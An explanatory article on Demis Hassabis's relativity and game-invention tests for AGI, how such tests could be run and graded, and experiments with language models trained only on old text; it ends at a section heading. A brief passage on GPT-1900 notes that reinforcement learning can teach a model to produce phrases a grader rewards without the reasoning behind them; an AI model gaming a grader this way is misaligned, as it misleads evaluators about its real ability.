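# Hassabis's two tests for AGI: rediscovering relativity and inventing a game like Go

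## What Hassabis proposed, and where he said it

Demis Hassabis, a British scientist and co-founder of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, has proposed two tests of whether a machine has artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the relativity test, which the press usually calls the Einstein test, a system given only texts written before a chosen year early in the twentieth century must arrive at one of Albert Einstein's theories of relativity. In the game-invention test, a system must invent a game as deep and elegant as Go, the ancient Chinese board game. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a world champion at Go in 2016, but people had invented the game thousands of years earlier. Both tests require a new idea, whereas most tests of AI require the system to answer a question that somebody else has set.

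Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean a system with all the cognitive abilities that humans have. He made most of the statements below while he was chief executive of DeepMind, later Google DeepMind. He gave up that post on 5 August 2026, in a restructuring that followed delayed models and several departures, as Nolan reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). He is now chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, according to 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026).

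### Go, AlphaGo and Move 37

Go has short rules: two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. The board allows about 10<sup>170</sup> positions, far more than the atoms in the observable universe, so no computer can check them all. AlphaGo first learned plausible moves from the games of human experts. It then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, and training reinforced the strategies that won. In a match it searched only the most promising lines of play, as Hassabis explained in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), an essay for the tenth anniversary of the program's victory over Lee Sedol in Seoul.

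In the second game of that match, professional commentators at first took AlphaGo's 37th move for a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where the program needed it to win. "Move 37" has since become shorthand for an original idea from a machine, but Hassabis uses it to illustrate a limit, because the move was a new strategy inside a game that humans had made.

He made that distinction as early as July 2022 in *Demis Hassabis*, a long Lex Fridman Podcast interview that covers the game-invention test in some detail. Hassabis, who had designed commercial video games in his teens, described three levels of creativity. The lowest is interpolation, in which a system averages the examples it has seen. A system shown millions of pictures of cats, for example, can produce an average cat. Move 37 belongs to the next level, extrapolation, because AlphaGo went beyond the human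 games it had learned from. The highest level is invention, which would mean coming up with chess or Go in the first place.

He also said he would ask a human designer for a beautiful game that takes five minutes to learn and more than one lifetime to master, with sessions that fit into three or four hours. In 2022, he thought there was no way to convey such abstract aims to a program.

### The statements in order of date

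Hassabis proposed both tests in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, a 23 January 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz (2025). He said that current systems could play Go at world-champion level, "but could a system invent Go?" He also asked whether a system could find relativity with the information that Einstein had, but he named no cutoff year for that information. He said the ability to invent hypotheses had always been a benchmark of his for AGI.

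Hassabis described a procedure for the relativity test in July 2025, when he returned to the Lex Fridman Podcast. In the podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, he suggested giving a system everything written up to 1900 and seeing whether it could come up with both special and general relativity. He called such feats "lighthouse moments" and wanted to see several of them, in more than one domain. He also proposed testing the system on tens of thousands of cognitive tasks that humans can do, then giving a few hundred of the world's leading experts a month or two to look for an obvious flaw.

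At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis widened the list again. Kantrowitz reports in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy* that Hassabis asked for a new theory of physics on the order of general relativity, a new genre of art like those Picasso or Mozart created, and physical skill. By this standard, solving open problems would not be enough, no matter how many.

The most careful version is in Hassabis and Manyika's *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), a conversation between the two Google colleagues that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences published in its Winter/Spring issue. In this version, the cutoff is 1910 and the target is general relativity. Hassabis's answer for the systems of the time was "clearly no". He said he would want to see several such inventions before a system could even start to be a candidate for AGI, and an exhaustive search for holes would follow.

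At the India AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026, Hassabis proposed training a system on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity. He added, in Asia Business Daily's rendering (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026), "If that is possible, that would be AGI." Taken literally, this means one success would be enough, which contradicts what he told Manyika and Fridman. Those longer interviews are the better guide to his view, since in both he was answering a direct question about how anyone would know that AGI had arrived.

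Hassabis wrote out the game-invention test himself in the anniversary essay of 10 March 2026. A system would have to invent a game "as deep and elegant, and as worthy of study as Go". The last condition is new and depends on people's judgement over time, which the 2022 brief did not mention.

In June he went back to special relativity. Sina's *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026), an edited interview in Chinese, has him proposing a cutoff of 1901 and asking a system to rediscover the theory. He said the result would matter in practice because developers could then ask a system that passed to extend string theory or propose a hypothesis about dark matter. He allowed that such proposals would still need years of experiments, but said a worthwhile conjecture would already be an achievement.

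### Two theories, two cutoffs

Einstein published special relativity in 1905. It holds that the speed of light is the same for all uniformly moving observers, and that time and length therefore depend on motion. General relativity, which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time, followed in 1915. The 1901 cutoff belongs with special relativity and the 1911 cutoff with general relativity, each four years before the theory was published. Press reports often pair these cutoffs with the wrong theories.

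*被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), an October article, is an example of the mix-up. It gives the February proposal a cutoff of 1901 and a target of Einstein's 1905 papers, including those on the photoelectric effect and on Brownian motion, the jittering of small particles in a fluid. Asia Business Daily, writing at the time of the summit, reported a cutoff of 1911 and a target of general relativity.

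The difference matters to anyone running the test. A model with a 1911 cutoff may have been trained on six years of papers on special relativity, so it could produce that theory from memory. A model with a 1901 cutoff that has to reach general relativity must make two discoveries, the second of which took Einstein another ten years. Hassabis is partly responsible for the confusion, since his July 2025 version, the hardest he has put forward, asked for both theories from a single cutoff of 1900.

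### Why he sets the bar there

Hassabis told Manyika that the brain is the only proof anyone has that general intelligence is possible, and that humans, whose minds evolved for hunting and gathering, went on to invent the scientific method and build telescopes and jets. He concludes that nobody can be sure they have built a fully general system until it matches everything this "brain architecture" is known to have done. Relativity is a convenient example of those achievements because historians know roughly what Einstein had to work with and when he finished. In the June interview, Hassabis said he would not be convinced by a system that met only the looser standard of completing economically valuable tasks.

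Current systems are also uneven, or "jagged", as Hassabis puts it. When he spoke to Manyika, models could solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and still make mistakes in elementary mathematics if someone phrased the question slightly differently, which a human mathematician would not do. He pairs the two tests with a broad check for consistency because a system could produce a spectacular result in physics and still have large gaps elsewhere.

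The reason he returns to most often is the difference between answering a question and posing one. "Picking the right question is the hardest part of science," he told Fridman in 2025, and he thinks coming up with a really good conjecture is harder than solving it. He said a good conjecture should split the space of possible hypotheses roughly in two, so that scientists learn something whether it turns out true or false, and that they should be able to test it with the technology they have.

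His account of DeepMind's successes shows why he expects this to be difficult for machines. He told Manyika that he looks for problems with three features: an enormous space of combinations, enough data or a simulator from which to learn the shape of that space, and a clear objective to maximise or minimise. Go has all three, and its objective is to win. Inventing a game has no such objective, and neither does looking for a new theory of space and time when nobody has said that the old one is wrong. In July 2025 Hassabis thought that the systems of the day, if told to "invent a game as good as Go", would not know how to narrow the task down to something tractable. He also thought that simple search on top of a model, which had been enough to find Move 37, would not be enough here.

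Hassabis's remarks from 2025 and early 2026 describe systems that newer ones have since replaced, so how far they still hold has to be tested. Researchers have begun to train models on old text and to have AI systems design games.

### A moving forecast

Hassabis has grown more confident that AGI is near, though the figures he has given have changed less consistently. In May 2026 he attributed this confidence to a growing sense that the industry had found the right technical path, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). When he changed jobs in August, he wrote that AGI felt "close at hand". In October he said "I'm updating nearer and nearer" in a *Wall Street Journal* profile, which Kanchwala (2026) summarises in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

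| Date | Source | Cutoff and theory | Forecast for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Kantrowitz | No year; relativity | Three to five years |
| July 2025 | Lex Fridman Podcast | 1900; special and general | 50% chance by 2030 |
| January 2026 | Kantrowitz | No year; a theory like general relativity | Five to ten years |
| February 2026 | Asia Business Daily | 1911; general | Probably after 2030 |
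| May 2026 | Axios | – | Around 2030, possibly 2029 |
| June 2026 | Sina | 1901; special | – |
| October 2026 | Kanchwala | 1911; general | Two to three years |

In calendar years, Hassabis's January 2025 forecast was 2028–2030. In January 2026 it was 2031–2036, and by October 2026 it was late 2028 or 2029, back within the January 2025 range. Kanchwala relays the *Journal*'s statement that Hassabis had said three to five years "earlier in 2026" and notes that other outlets report longer figures for the same months. The longer figure is right for January, because the Davos transcript records him giving it.

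Hassabis did not loosen his standard over the same period. The cutoff year varied, and he added art and sport at Davos, but he never dropped the demand for invention on Einstein's level. If the definition and the October forecast both stand, he expects that by about 2029 somebody will have built a system that could find relativity from the physics that came before it. That is a much bolder prediction than the same dates would be from someone who defines AGI as competence at office work.

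### Is this a test of superintelligence?

Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, objects that a standard like this describes superintelligence, because almost no human could meet it. Benrimoh and colleagues, who wrote a protocol for a similar test, also called theirs a test of superintelligence at first.

Kantrowitz put much the same argument to Hassabis at Davos. "Of course not," Hassabis replied, because individual humans such as Einstein and Feynman have come up with new theories. It is rare, but a human brain can do it. He reserves "superintelligence" for things no brain could do, such as thinking in 14 dimensions or taking in data directly from weather satellites.

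The reply is sound as a defence of either test alone. One person discovered general relativity, so discovering it is within human ability, even if few people could repeat it. The reply is weaker as a defence of the whole list, because a single system that matched Einstein in physics, Picasso in art and an Olympic athlete in movement would outdo every individual who has ever lived. Hassabis can still call that system human-level, but only because his standard is the human brain as a type, including everything that any brain has achieved.

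The dispute is about that standard. If the standard is a typical person, a machine could have general intelligence and still fail both tests, since nearly everyone alive would fail them. Musk and Hassabis could agree on exactly what a particular machine can do and still disagree about whether to call it AGI.

Hassabis's point that the brain is an existence proof supports a better argument for his tests than the one he gave on stage. People who could never have discovered relativity have the same kind of brain as Einstein, so his discovery is good evidence of what that kind of brain can do. A new machine design has no such record, so until a system of that design produces an original idea of comparable depth, its builders are guessing about its range, even if it does well on ordinary tasks. This justifies the tests as a way of becoming sure, but a machine could still have general intelligence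 for some time before anyone could show it.

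## How to set up and mark the relativity test

Hassabis has named a corpus and a target for the relativity test, but he has never published a procedure. The fullest one in print is by Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025), in *The Einstein Test*. They revised it in May 2026 with two more authors, David Harel and Peter Stone. It can be used for any historical discovery, and special relativity is their main example:

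1. The developers give a committee of historians of science, AI researchers and experts in the relevant field a description of their system and of how they will train it.
2. Only then does the committee reveal which discovery the system must make.
3. The committee assembles a corpus of everything people knew before that discovery and nothing they learned afterwards. The system trains on this corpus and can consult it during the test.
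4. The committee poses questions that were open at the time, in words that do not hint at the solution.
5. A separate team acts as research assistant. If the system asks for an experiment that people of the period could have carried out, the team supplies the result. Otherwise the system must first invent the apparatus.
6. The run ends when the system submits an answer or gives up. To pass, the answer must be formally equivalent to the historical theory or go beyond it.

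The secrecy in step 2 stops developers from tailoring a system to one discovery. Relativity can't be kept secret, because Hassabis has already announced it as the target. A developer could, perhaps without meaning to cheat, give extra weight to papers on the speed of light or drill the system on thought experiments about trains and clocks. One remedy is to finalize the whole training recipe using other periods and discoveries, then apply it unchanged to the relativity corpus.

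### What each cutoff leaves in

In 1901 most physicists believed that light was a wave in a medium, the ether, that filled space. If so, the Earth's motion through the ether should make light seem to travel at slightly different speeds in different directions. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for this difference in 1887 and found none. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz each suggested that objects shrink along their direction of motion by just enough to hide it. By 1900 Henri Poincaré had also noticed that if moving observers set their clocks by exchanging light signals, two events that are simultaneous by those clocks may not be simultaneous by clocks at rest in the ether.

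A corpus that ends in 1901 even contains the central equations of special relativity, in an equivalent form that Joseph Larmor had published by 1900. They convert the position *x* and time *t* of an event into the position and time for an observer who moves at speed *v*:

*x*′ = γ(*x* − *vt*), *t*′ = γ(*t* − *vx*/*c*<sup>2</sup>), where γ = 1/√(1 − *v*<sup>2</sup>/*c*<sup>2</sup>)

Here *c* is the speed of light. Lorentz treated *t*′ as a mathematical aid and kept the ether. In 1905 Einstein derived the same equations from two assumptions, that the speed of light is constant and that the laws of physics are the same for all uniformly moving observers. He took *t*′ to be the time that a moving clock shows, and his theory did not need the ether.

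A system with a 1901 cutoff has little algebra left to do, but it has to see that equations already in print are about time itself. This makes special relativity a borderline case for Benrimoh and colleagues, who want discoveries whose concepts were not present "in an appreciable form" beforehand. Their own cutoff, just before Einstein's paper, makes the task even easier than Hassabis's 1901 version, because by then Poincaré had published the exact equations and proposed the relativity principle as a general law of nature.

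A 1911 corpus contains special relativity, Hermann Minkowski's reformulation of it as the geometry of a four-dimensional spacetime, and the idea from which Einstein built general relativity, the equivalence principle of 1907. This principle holds that someone in a small closed room cannot tell gravity from acceleration. Einstein (1911), in *On the Influence of Gravitation on the Propagation of Light*, used it to argue that gravity bends light, so that a star seen close to the Sun should appear to shift by almost one arcsecond (1/3600 of a degree).

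"Knowledge up to 1911" could include or exclude that paper, depending on the month of the cutoff. The journal received it on 21 June 1911 and published it on 1 September, according to the editors of the Einstein Papers. Hassabis's 1910 cutoff excludes the paper but still includes the equivalence principle.

A model trained on text up to 1911 would still have to work out that gravity is the curvature of spacetime, and find the equations that determine how much curvature a given amount of matter produces. The mathematics of curved spaces was already in print, but nobody had used it for gravity. Einstein needed four more years, and in 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published a draft theory that turned out to be wrong. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) sorts discoveries in physics into new solutions, new laws, and new principles or mathematical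 frameworks, and places general relativity firmly in the last group. Even with Einstein's own hints in the corpus, the step from 1911 to general relativity is longer than the step from 1901 to special relativity.

### Asking the question without answering it

A language model needs some instruction, and any instruction narrows the search. Benrimoh and colleagues want historians to supply the questions that drove the original discoverers before they knew what they would find. They also say the system should not be led to think that a definite answer exists. But they break this rule when they suggest asking the system "to explain time dilation or the behaviour of light and electromagnetic waves".

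Time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks, is a consequence of special relativity. Larmor had calculated something like it for orbiting electrons, but nobody had observed it, and physicists did not see it as a fact to be explained. A system that reads this prompt learns one of the theory's strangest results before it starts. The second half of the example is much less likely to reveal the theory.

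Even a historically accurate question can give the system a lot of help. Einstein's 1905 paper opens with a magnet and a coil of wire. The current in the coil depends only on how the two move relative to each other, but the theory of the day explained it differently depending on which one moved. Other physicists knew this and were not much troubled by it. If a committee puts the magnet and the coil in its prompt, the system no longer has to pick out the problem for itself, as Einstein did.

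That choice is a large part of what Hassabis wants to test. Shalyt and colleagues write that the formulation of the question "often constitutes the discovery itself". Wolf similarly writes in *The Einstein AI model* that he was an excellent student and then a mediocre researcher, because he could answer questions but found it hard to doubt what he had learned. The procedure of Benrimoh and colleagues, followed exactly, would measure the ability to answer questions.

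What a hint reveals also depends on the cutoff. Einstein liked to imagine a person in a falling lift, who feels no weight. If the prompt describes this scene, it gives a system with a 1900 cutoff the equivalence principle. A system with a 1911 cutoff could already have read about the principle, but the prompt would still indicate which of several thousand ideas to take seriously.

A tester could run the same system several times with different amounts of help and report every result. The most open prompt would ask only which problems in physics most deserve work and what the system would propose. The second would list twenty open problems of the period, the third would name the failure to detect the ether, and the last would describe the magnet and the coil. Success with the most open prompt would be evidence that the system can find a question. If it succeeded only with the last, that would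 show that it can answer a question it is given. Testers should also write their follow-up questions in advance, since an examiner who knows the theory and keeps asking "are you sure about absolute time?" will steer the system towards it.

### Marking the answer

Formal equivalence is a poor pass mark for special relativity. Lorentz's finished ether theory uses the same equations and predicts the same measurements, so a system could meet the criterion and still keep the ether. Because no experiment can distinguish the two theories, the judges would have to read the argument and decide whether the system had rejected absolute rest and treated *t*′ as real time for every kind of clock.

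General relativity is easier to mark, because it differs from its rivals in numbers. One of these concerns the planet Mercury. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves slowly round with each orbit, and the pull of the other planets accounts for most of this movement. Long before 1911, astronomers knew that about 43 arcseconds per century were left over. In general relativity the extra movement per orbit is

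6π*GM* / [*c*<sup>2</sup>*a*(1 − *e*<sup>2</sup>)]

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the mass of the Sun, *a* half the long axis of the orbit and *e* a measure of how stretched the orbit is. For Mercury this comes to 0.1035 arcseconds, and Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, which gives 43. The formula has no adjustable number in it, so the match is impressive.

But a system that has read the figure of 43 arcseconds can also work backwards from it. The astronomer Asaph Hall did this in 1894 by changing Newton's law, in which gravity weakens with the square of the distance. He raised the exponent from 2 to 2.00000016, which reproduces Mercury's motion but doesn't explain it. Precision can't distinguish Hall's law from general relativity either, since Einstein wrote in *The Experimental Confirmation of the General Theory of Relativity*, in the Einstein Papers, that the observed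 figure was uncertain by a few arcseconds.

The bending of starlight is a better check because nobody had measured it by 1911. If light falls towards the Sun as matter does under Newton's law, a ray that grazes the Sun's edge bends by 2*GM*/(*c*<sup>2</sup>*R*), or about 0.87 arcseconds, where *R* is the Sun's radius. In general relativity, the curvature of space adds the same amount, for a total of 1.75 arcseconds.

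The smaller figure is not evidence of new physics. The physics blog Backreaction (2008) points out that Henry Cavendish had calculated a similar deflection well before Einstein. Einstein actually gave 0.83 in 1911 because he rounded the angle to four millionths of a radian, so judges should compare formulas before comparing decimals.

| Theory | Mercury's extra movement (arcseconds per century) | Bending of starlight at the Sun's edge (arcseconds) |
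|---|---|---|
| Newton's law | 0 | 0, or 0.87 if gravity acts on light |
| Hall's adjusted law, 1894 | 43, by fitting | 0, or 0.87 if gravity acts on light |
| Einstein's argument of 1911 | – | 0.87 (he gave 0.83) |
| Einstein and Grossmann's draft, 1913 | 18 | 0.87 |
| General relativity, 1915 | 43, without fitting | 1.75 |

Benrimoh and colleagues suggest that judges might also give partial scores according to how close a system comes to a known physical quantity. The table shows that such scores could mislead, because on Mercury alone Hall's adjustment gets full marks and the 1913 draft gets less than half. Yet the draft already treated gravity as the geometry of spacetime, and Einstein finished the theory two years later. A partial score is useful only if it rests on a quantity the system could not have looked up and the judges separately assess what kind of theory the system has produced.

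The starlight check also exposes a problem with the research assistant in step 5. A capable system with a 1911 cutoff might well ask for photographs of stars near the Sun during a total eclipse, as Einstein did that year. Cost would be a weak reason to refuse, since *A Determination of the Deflection of Light by the Sun's Gravitational Field* (Dyson, Eddington and Davidson, 1920) records that the organisers of the 1919 eclipse expeditions applied for £1,100. But if the team replies "1.75 arcseconds", it gives away a factor of two that Einstein found by theory alone.

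Supplying only what astronomers of the time reported would not help either. Early in 1919 William Campbell, director of the Lick Observatory, wrote that American measurements from the 1918 eclipse definitely ruled out Einstein's value, as Earman and Glymour (1980) recount. Dyson and colleagues thought those measurements too inaccurate to decide anything. They also noted that observations of the Sun's spectrum had not yet shown the reddening of light that the theory predicts. An assistant that supplied only these reports could therefore have led a system to abandon the correct theory. The safest rule is to withhold all eclipse results until the system has committed to a number.

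### How many discoveries?

One success would leave room for doubt, since a stray sentence in the corpus or a careless word in the prompt might explain it. A system that submits thousands of theories may also include the right one by luck, and the person who picks it out will already know relativity. The system should therefore choose a single final answer in each run, and testers should report how many runs failed.

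Benrimoh and colleagues would regard one rediscovery as remarkable and "5 or 10" as extraordinary, though in their revised version they leave the number to the committee. A rough calculation supports requiring at least five. If each pass had a 20% chance of being due to leakage and the cases were independent, the chance that leakage explained all five would be 0.2<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.03%. The cases will not be independent if the same people build every corpus and write every prompt, so five discoveries from different centuries and fields, with different committees, would be stronger evidence than ten from early twentieth-century physics.

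The set should also include cases in which the old theory was right. In the 1840s astronomers could not account for the motion of Uranus, and the explanation was an unseen planet, Neptune. Some of them later proposed another unseen planet to explain Mercury's orbit, but that time Newton's law was wrong. A system that rejects the old theory whenever it finds an anomaly would get Mercury right and Uranus wrong.

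Some discoveries are much easier to test cleanly than relativity. Panchekha proposes Johannes Kepler's finding that planets move in ellipses. Kepler worked from Tycho Brahe's existing observations and got little help from the astronomical theory of his day, so a tester could supply the data and ignore most of the surrounding literature. But as Panchekha says, this is nearly pure data analysis, whereas Einstein developed general relativity when data were scarce. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) emphasizes this contrast. Kepler's ellipses would be a sensible preliminary test, but passing it would be little evidence of the ability that interests Hassabis.

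### Invented worlds and unsolved problems

Shalyt and colleagues suggest giving an AI an artificial world with hidden laws and seeing whether it can invent a simple theory of that world. Nobody has written about such a world, so the answer can't be in the AI's training data. Testers can therefore use the strongest current model instead of training a weaker one on old books. They can also generate hundreds of worlds and report a success rate.

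A current language model would recognise relativity at once, so it should be tested in a simulated world whose laws are in no textbook. A simulation of relativity would suit a program that starts without any physics, such as the "AI physicist" that MIT researchers used in 2018 to derive the laws of several simulated worlds from the movements of a ball. Science Focus describes a simulation in which objects seem to gain mass as they speed up, from which an AI might work out *E* = *mc*<sup>2</sup>. Disguising a known discovery is a weaker safeguard than inventing new laws. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, restates landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms of their fields, but a model that has read about a discovery may still recognise it.

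Yin (2024), in *"Turing Tests" For An AI Scientist*, takes the opposite approach, keeping the real laws but barring the AI from training on human knowledge. In some of the tests, the AI is not even allowed to know calculus. The seven tests include finding Kepler's laws from the positions of planets and Maxwell's equations from a simulator of electricity and magnetism. Yin would count passing a majority of them as significant progress towards an AI scientist. This design controls leakage well, but it excludes any system that learned to reason from human text, including every current language model.

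Accurate prediction inside a simulated world is not enough to pass. The MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and his colleagues gave a model of orbital mechanics several virtual planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model produced a different law for each system, and every one was wrong, according to the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily. Judges should ask for one law that covers all the examples, then test it on a system the model has not seen.

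An invented world also poses a more clearly defined problem than the one Einstein faced, because the AI knows there is a law to find and the designer has decided what the AI can measure. Einstein had to find fault with physics that most of his colleagues thought basically sound. A designer could better imitate his situation by adding a library of textbooks and papers by the world's imaginary scientists, who share a successful but mistaken theory. The AI would then have to notice the mistake without being told there was one.

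A test could also use present-day science, which would require no simulation. Wolf suggests taking a recent discovery that a model has not been trained on and seeing whether it starts to ask the right questions. The judges would have an answer to mark against, and the model could be trained on modern knowledge, but Wolf thinks that breakthroughs of the right size happen only once or twice a year. Benrimoh and colleagues propose a second phase of their competition in which the winning systems would get all current knowledge and a list of unsolved problems.

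An answer that nobody knows can't leak, but then judges have nothing to mark against and may have to wait years for an experiment. It can also be hard to say whether the people or the AI made the discovery. Anthropic (2026) describes a particle physics result from February 2026 in which people identified the problem, the harder part by Hassabis's standard, and an AI model found a simple formula that they had missed.

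Shalyt and colleagues think it would be useful to run several of these tests on the same system. If it could find the laws of invented worlds and rediscover relativity from old texts, but produced nothing comparable in current physics, the reason might be the nature of the undiscovered theories rather than a weakness in the AI. Those theories may be too complicated to state simply, or impossible to test with any experiment that people can afford.

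## What models trained on old text have achieved

No model trained only on old text has yet arrived at relativity. Researchers have built several such models, but all are small, and their training text is scarce and badly scanned. The strongest current models can't be tested this way because their training data includes text about Einstein, so the evidence from them so far comes from their work on other problems.

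### Machina Mirabilis

Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, released the historical language model Machina Mirabilis, which he also calls GPT-1900, in April 2026. It has 3.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). According to Science and Technology Daily's summary of a September 2026 report by Philip Ball in *Nature*, Hla wanted to see whether a model with no knowledge from after 1900 could produce quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity.

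*GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* lists four stages of training. The model first learned to continue text from about 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of pre-1900 writing. It then trained on additional physics texts, and after that on examples of how to respond to questions about physics. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempted problems and was trained to favor the kinds of responses that scored well. Each problem described an observation that contradicts nineteenth-century physics, such as the spectrum of light from hot objects or the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model had to work out why the old theory failed.

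Einstein explained the photoelectric effect in 1905 by proposing that light comes in separate packets of energy. One of Machina Mirabilis's better answers was that light breaks up into a great many independent pulses. The answer resembles Einstein's proposal but goes no further, whereas Einstein added that a packet's energy is proportional to the light's frequency, which physicists could test. The model's wording may also have come from its training text, since the physicist George Stokes had described X-rays in 1897 as a succession of independent pulses in the ether.

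The model failed most of the time. According to Science and Technology Daily, it usually imitated the language of old books without grasping how the phenomena were related. Even when Hla described Einstein's lift thought experiment to it, the model did not produce general relativity.

One intermediate version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, and a later version did better. He saved the intermediate version at the training step where its score peaked, which makes it look better than it was. The problems were much easier than Einstein's, since each one stated that something was wrong with existing physics. A grader who knows modern physics may also reward phrases that sound like it, so reinforcement learning can teach a model the phrases without the reasoning.

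Modern knowledge could also have reached GPT-1900 in other ways. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hla used a modern language model to write example answers for GPT-1900. In his model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, Hla says that the standard base model saw some text from after 1900, and he offers a stricter version. He also trained *GPT-1905* on about 40 billion tokens of text that ends just before Einstein's 1905 papers.

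A useful control would be a model of the same size trained on text about relativity, to show whether 3.3 billion parameters are enough even to restate the theory. Hla trained one, *GPT-1964*, on text from 1900 to 1964, but he describes it as "mostly useless" because he overtrained it on newspapers and it now writes only in their style.

### talkie and the models with a 1913 cutoff

In the same month, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) described a larger historical model in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Radford had earlier helped create OpenAI's GPT models. The three authors mention Hassabis's question about 1911 and general relativity as the kind of experiment that historical models could make possible. A model with a 1930 cutoff cannot be used for that experiment, but their work shows the problems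 a cleaner attempt would have to overcome.

Levine and colleagues tested whether talkie could learn something far outside its corpus by giving it a few programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asking for new ones. It managed only one-line programs and small changes to the examples. Given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The researchers take this as a sign that the model understands inverse functions. This is a much smaller achievement than rediscovering relativity, though results on the test improved slowly as the models grew.

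talkie also has knowledge that it should not have. When someone asked who was president of the United States in 1936, an earlier version with 7 billion parameters named Franklin Roosevelt and listed his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version knows about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Such facts can enter through a wrong date in a library catalogue, or through a modern introduction to an old book. Levine and colleagues had built a filter to catch documents like these, and it missed some.

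Two projects have built models with a cutoff of 1913, close to the one Hassabis proposed for general relativity. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes the first, Ranke-4B, as a family of 4-billion-parameter models trained on 80 billion tokens, with 1913 as the earliest cutoff. Luo and colleagues built the second, TypewriterLM, which has 7.2 billion parameters and a corpus of 54 billion tokens. They name the Einstein test as a use that requires a model free of leakage.

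Luo and colleagues went further than Hla or the talkie team to keep modern language out of post-training. An example answer could contain only words from a particular passage published before 1913, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". A program threw out every answer that broke the rule. The restriction weakened the resulting model, TypewriterLM, only modestly, since judges preferred its answers to GPT-1900's in up to 46.5% of comparisons.

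Later text still leaked into the training data. Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both to long-running series whose later volumes the library had given the date of the first. Scientific journals are long-running series too, so the same mistake could put a 1920 paper on gravity into a corpus meant to end in 1911.

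To measure leakage, Luo and colleagues asked the models about historical events from before and after each cutoff. Even by a lenient standard, no model answered correctly about more than 0.9% of the later events. This is limited evidence against leakage, because the smaller models also recalled very little about the earlier events. TypewriterLM gave a correct account and the right year for only 6.2% of them. As models get better at recalling their training text, they will also get better at recalling whatever leaked into it, so a future model strong enough to attempt relativity will need a cleaner corpus than these had. A test on general history would also not reveal a leaked page of physics.

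*Wieszcz-XIX*, published in October, introduces models trained on 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918. The base model only continues text and does not answer questions.

### Why these failures say little about stronger models

Luo and colleagues tested several historical models and two modern ones on ARC, a multiple-choice test of school science. Most questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

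| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Before its extra physics training, GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the harder primary-school science questions. Qwen3-4B, a modern model of about the same size, got more than half of them right. A model as weak at basic science as GPT-1900 would not discover relativity, but its failure would not show that language models in general are unable to.

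Part of the gap comes from the language of the tests. Luo and colleagues rewrote another benchmark, which tests everyday common sense, in the prose of the 1800s. GPT-1900's score rose from 32.3% to 36.0%, while the modern model Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, which was still much higher.

The talkie team made a more direct comparison by training a "modern twin" with the same design and the same amount of computation on text from the web. The twin did better on average. Removing questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the difference, and the two models were similar in basic language and number skills. The team suspects the remaining difference is due to scanning errors and the subjects the old texts cover.

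Scanning errors make old text much harder for models to learn from. Software that converts page images into text garbles old type. A sample from *Pre-1900 Corpus*, Hla's training data, has an "Oossack soldier" where the newspaper presumably printed "Cossack". In the talkie team's experiments, models trained on conventional scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer AI-based scanning software makes fewer errors, but it sometimes inserts modern facts into the text, which is worse when a model is supposed to know only the past.

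The old corpora also contain little physics. Royal Society papers make up only 0.13% of TypewriterLM's tokens, though its library books include some science. The corpus is entirely in English, but Einstein published his early work on relativity in German. A model trained on text up to 1913 but not on the 1907 paper on the equivalence principle would face a much harder task than the one Hassabis described.

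Levine and colleagues estimate that they could expand their corpus to well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. They planned to release an intermediate model, at the level of GPT-3, in the summer of 2026. Current systems are far more capable than either model. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) describes a Yale study in which physicists reviewed 250 supposedly wrong answers by AI models and found only 12 real physics errors. After the researchers corrected the faulty questions, the best scores on the tests reached 94%.

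Machina Mirabilis therefore shows that 3.3 billion parameters and 22 billion tokens are not enough with Hla's methods. It can't show whether the methods behind the strongest models would work if enough clean old text existed. Because nobody can write more old text, a shortage of it may remain the obstacle.

### Zahavy's missing jump

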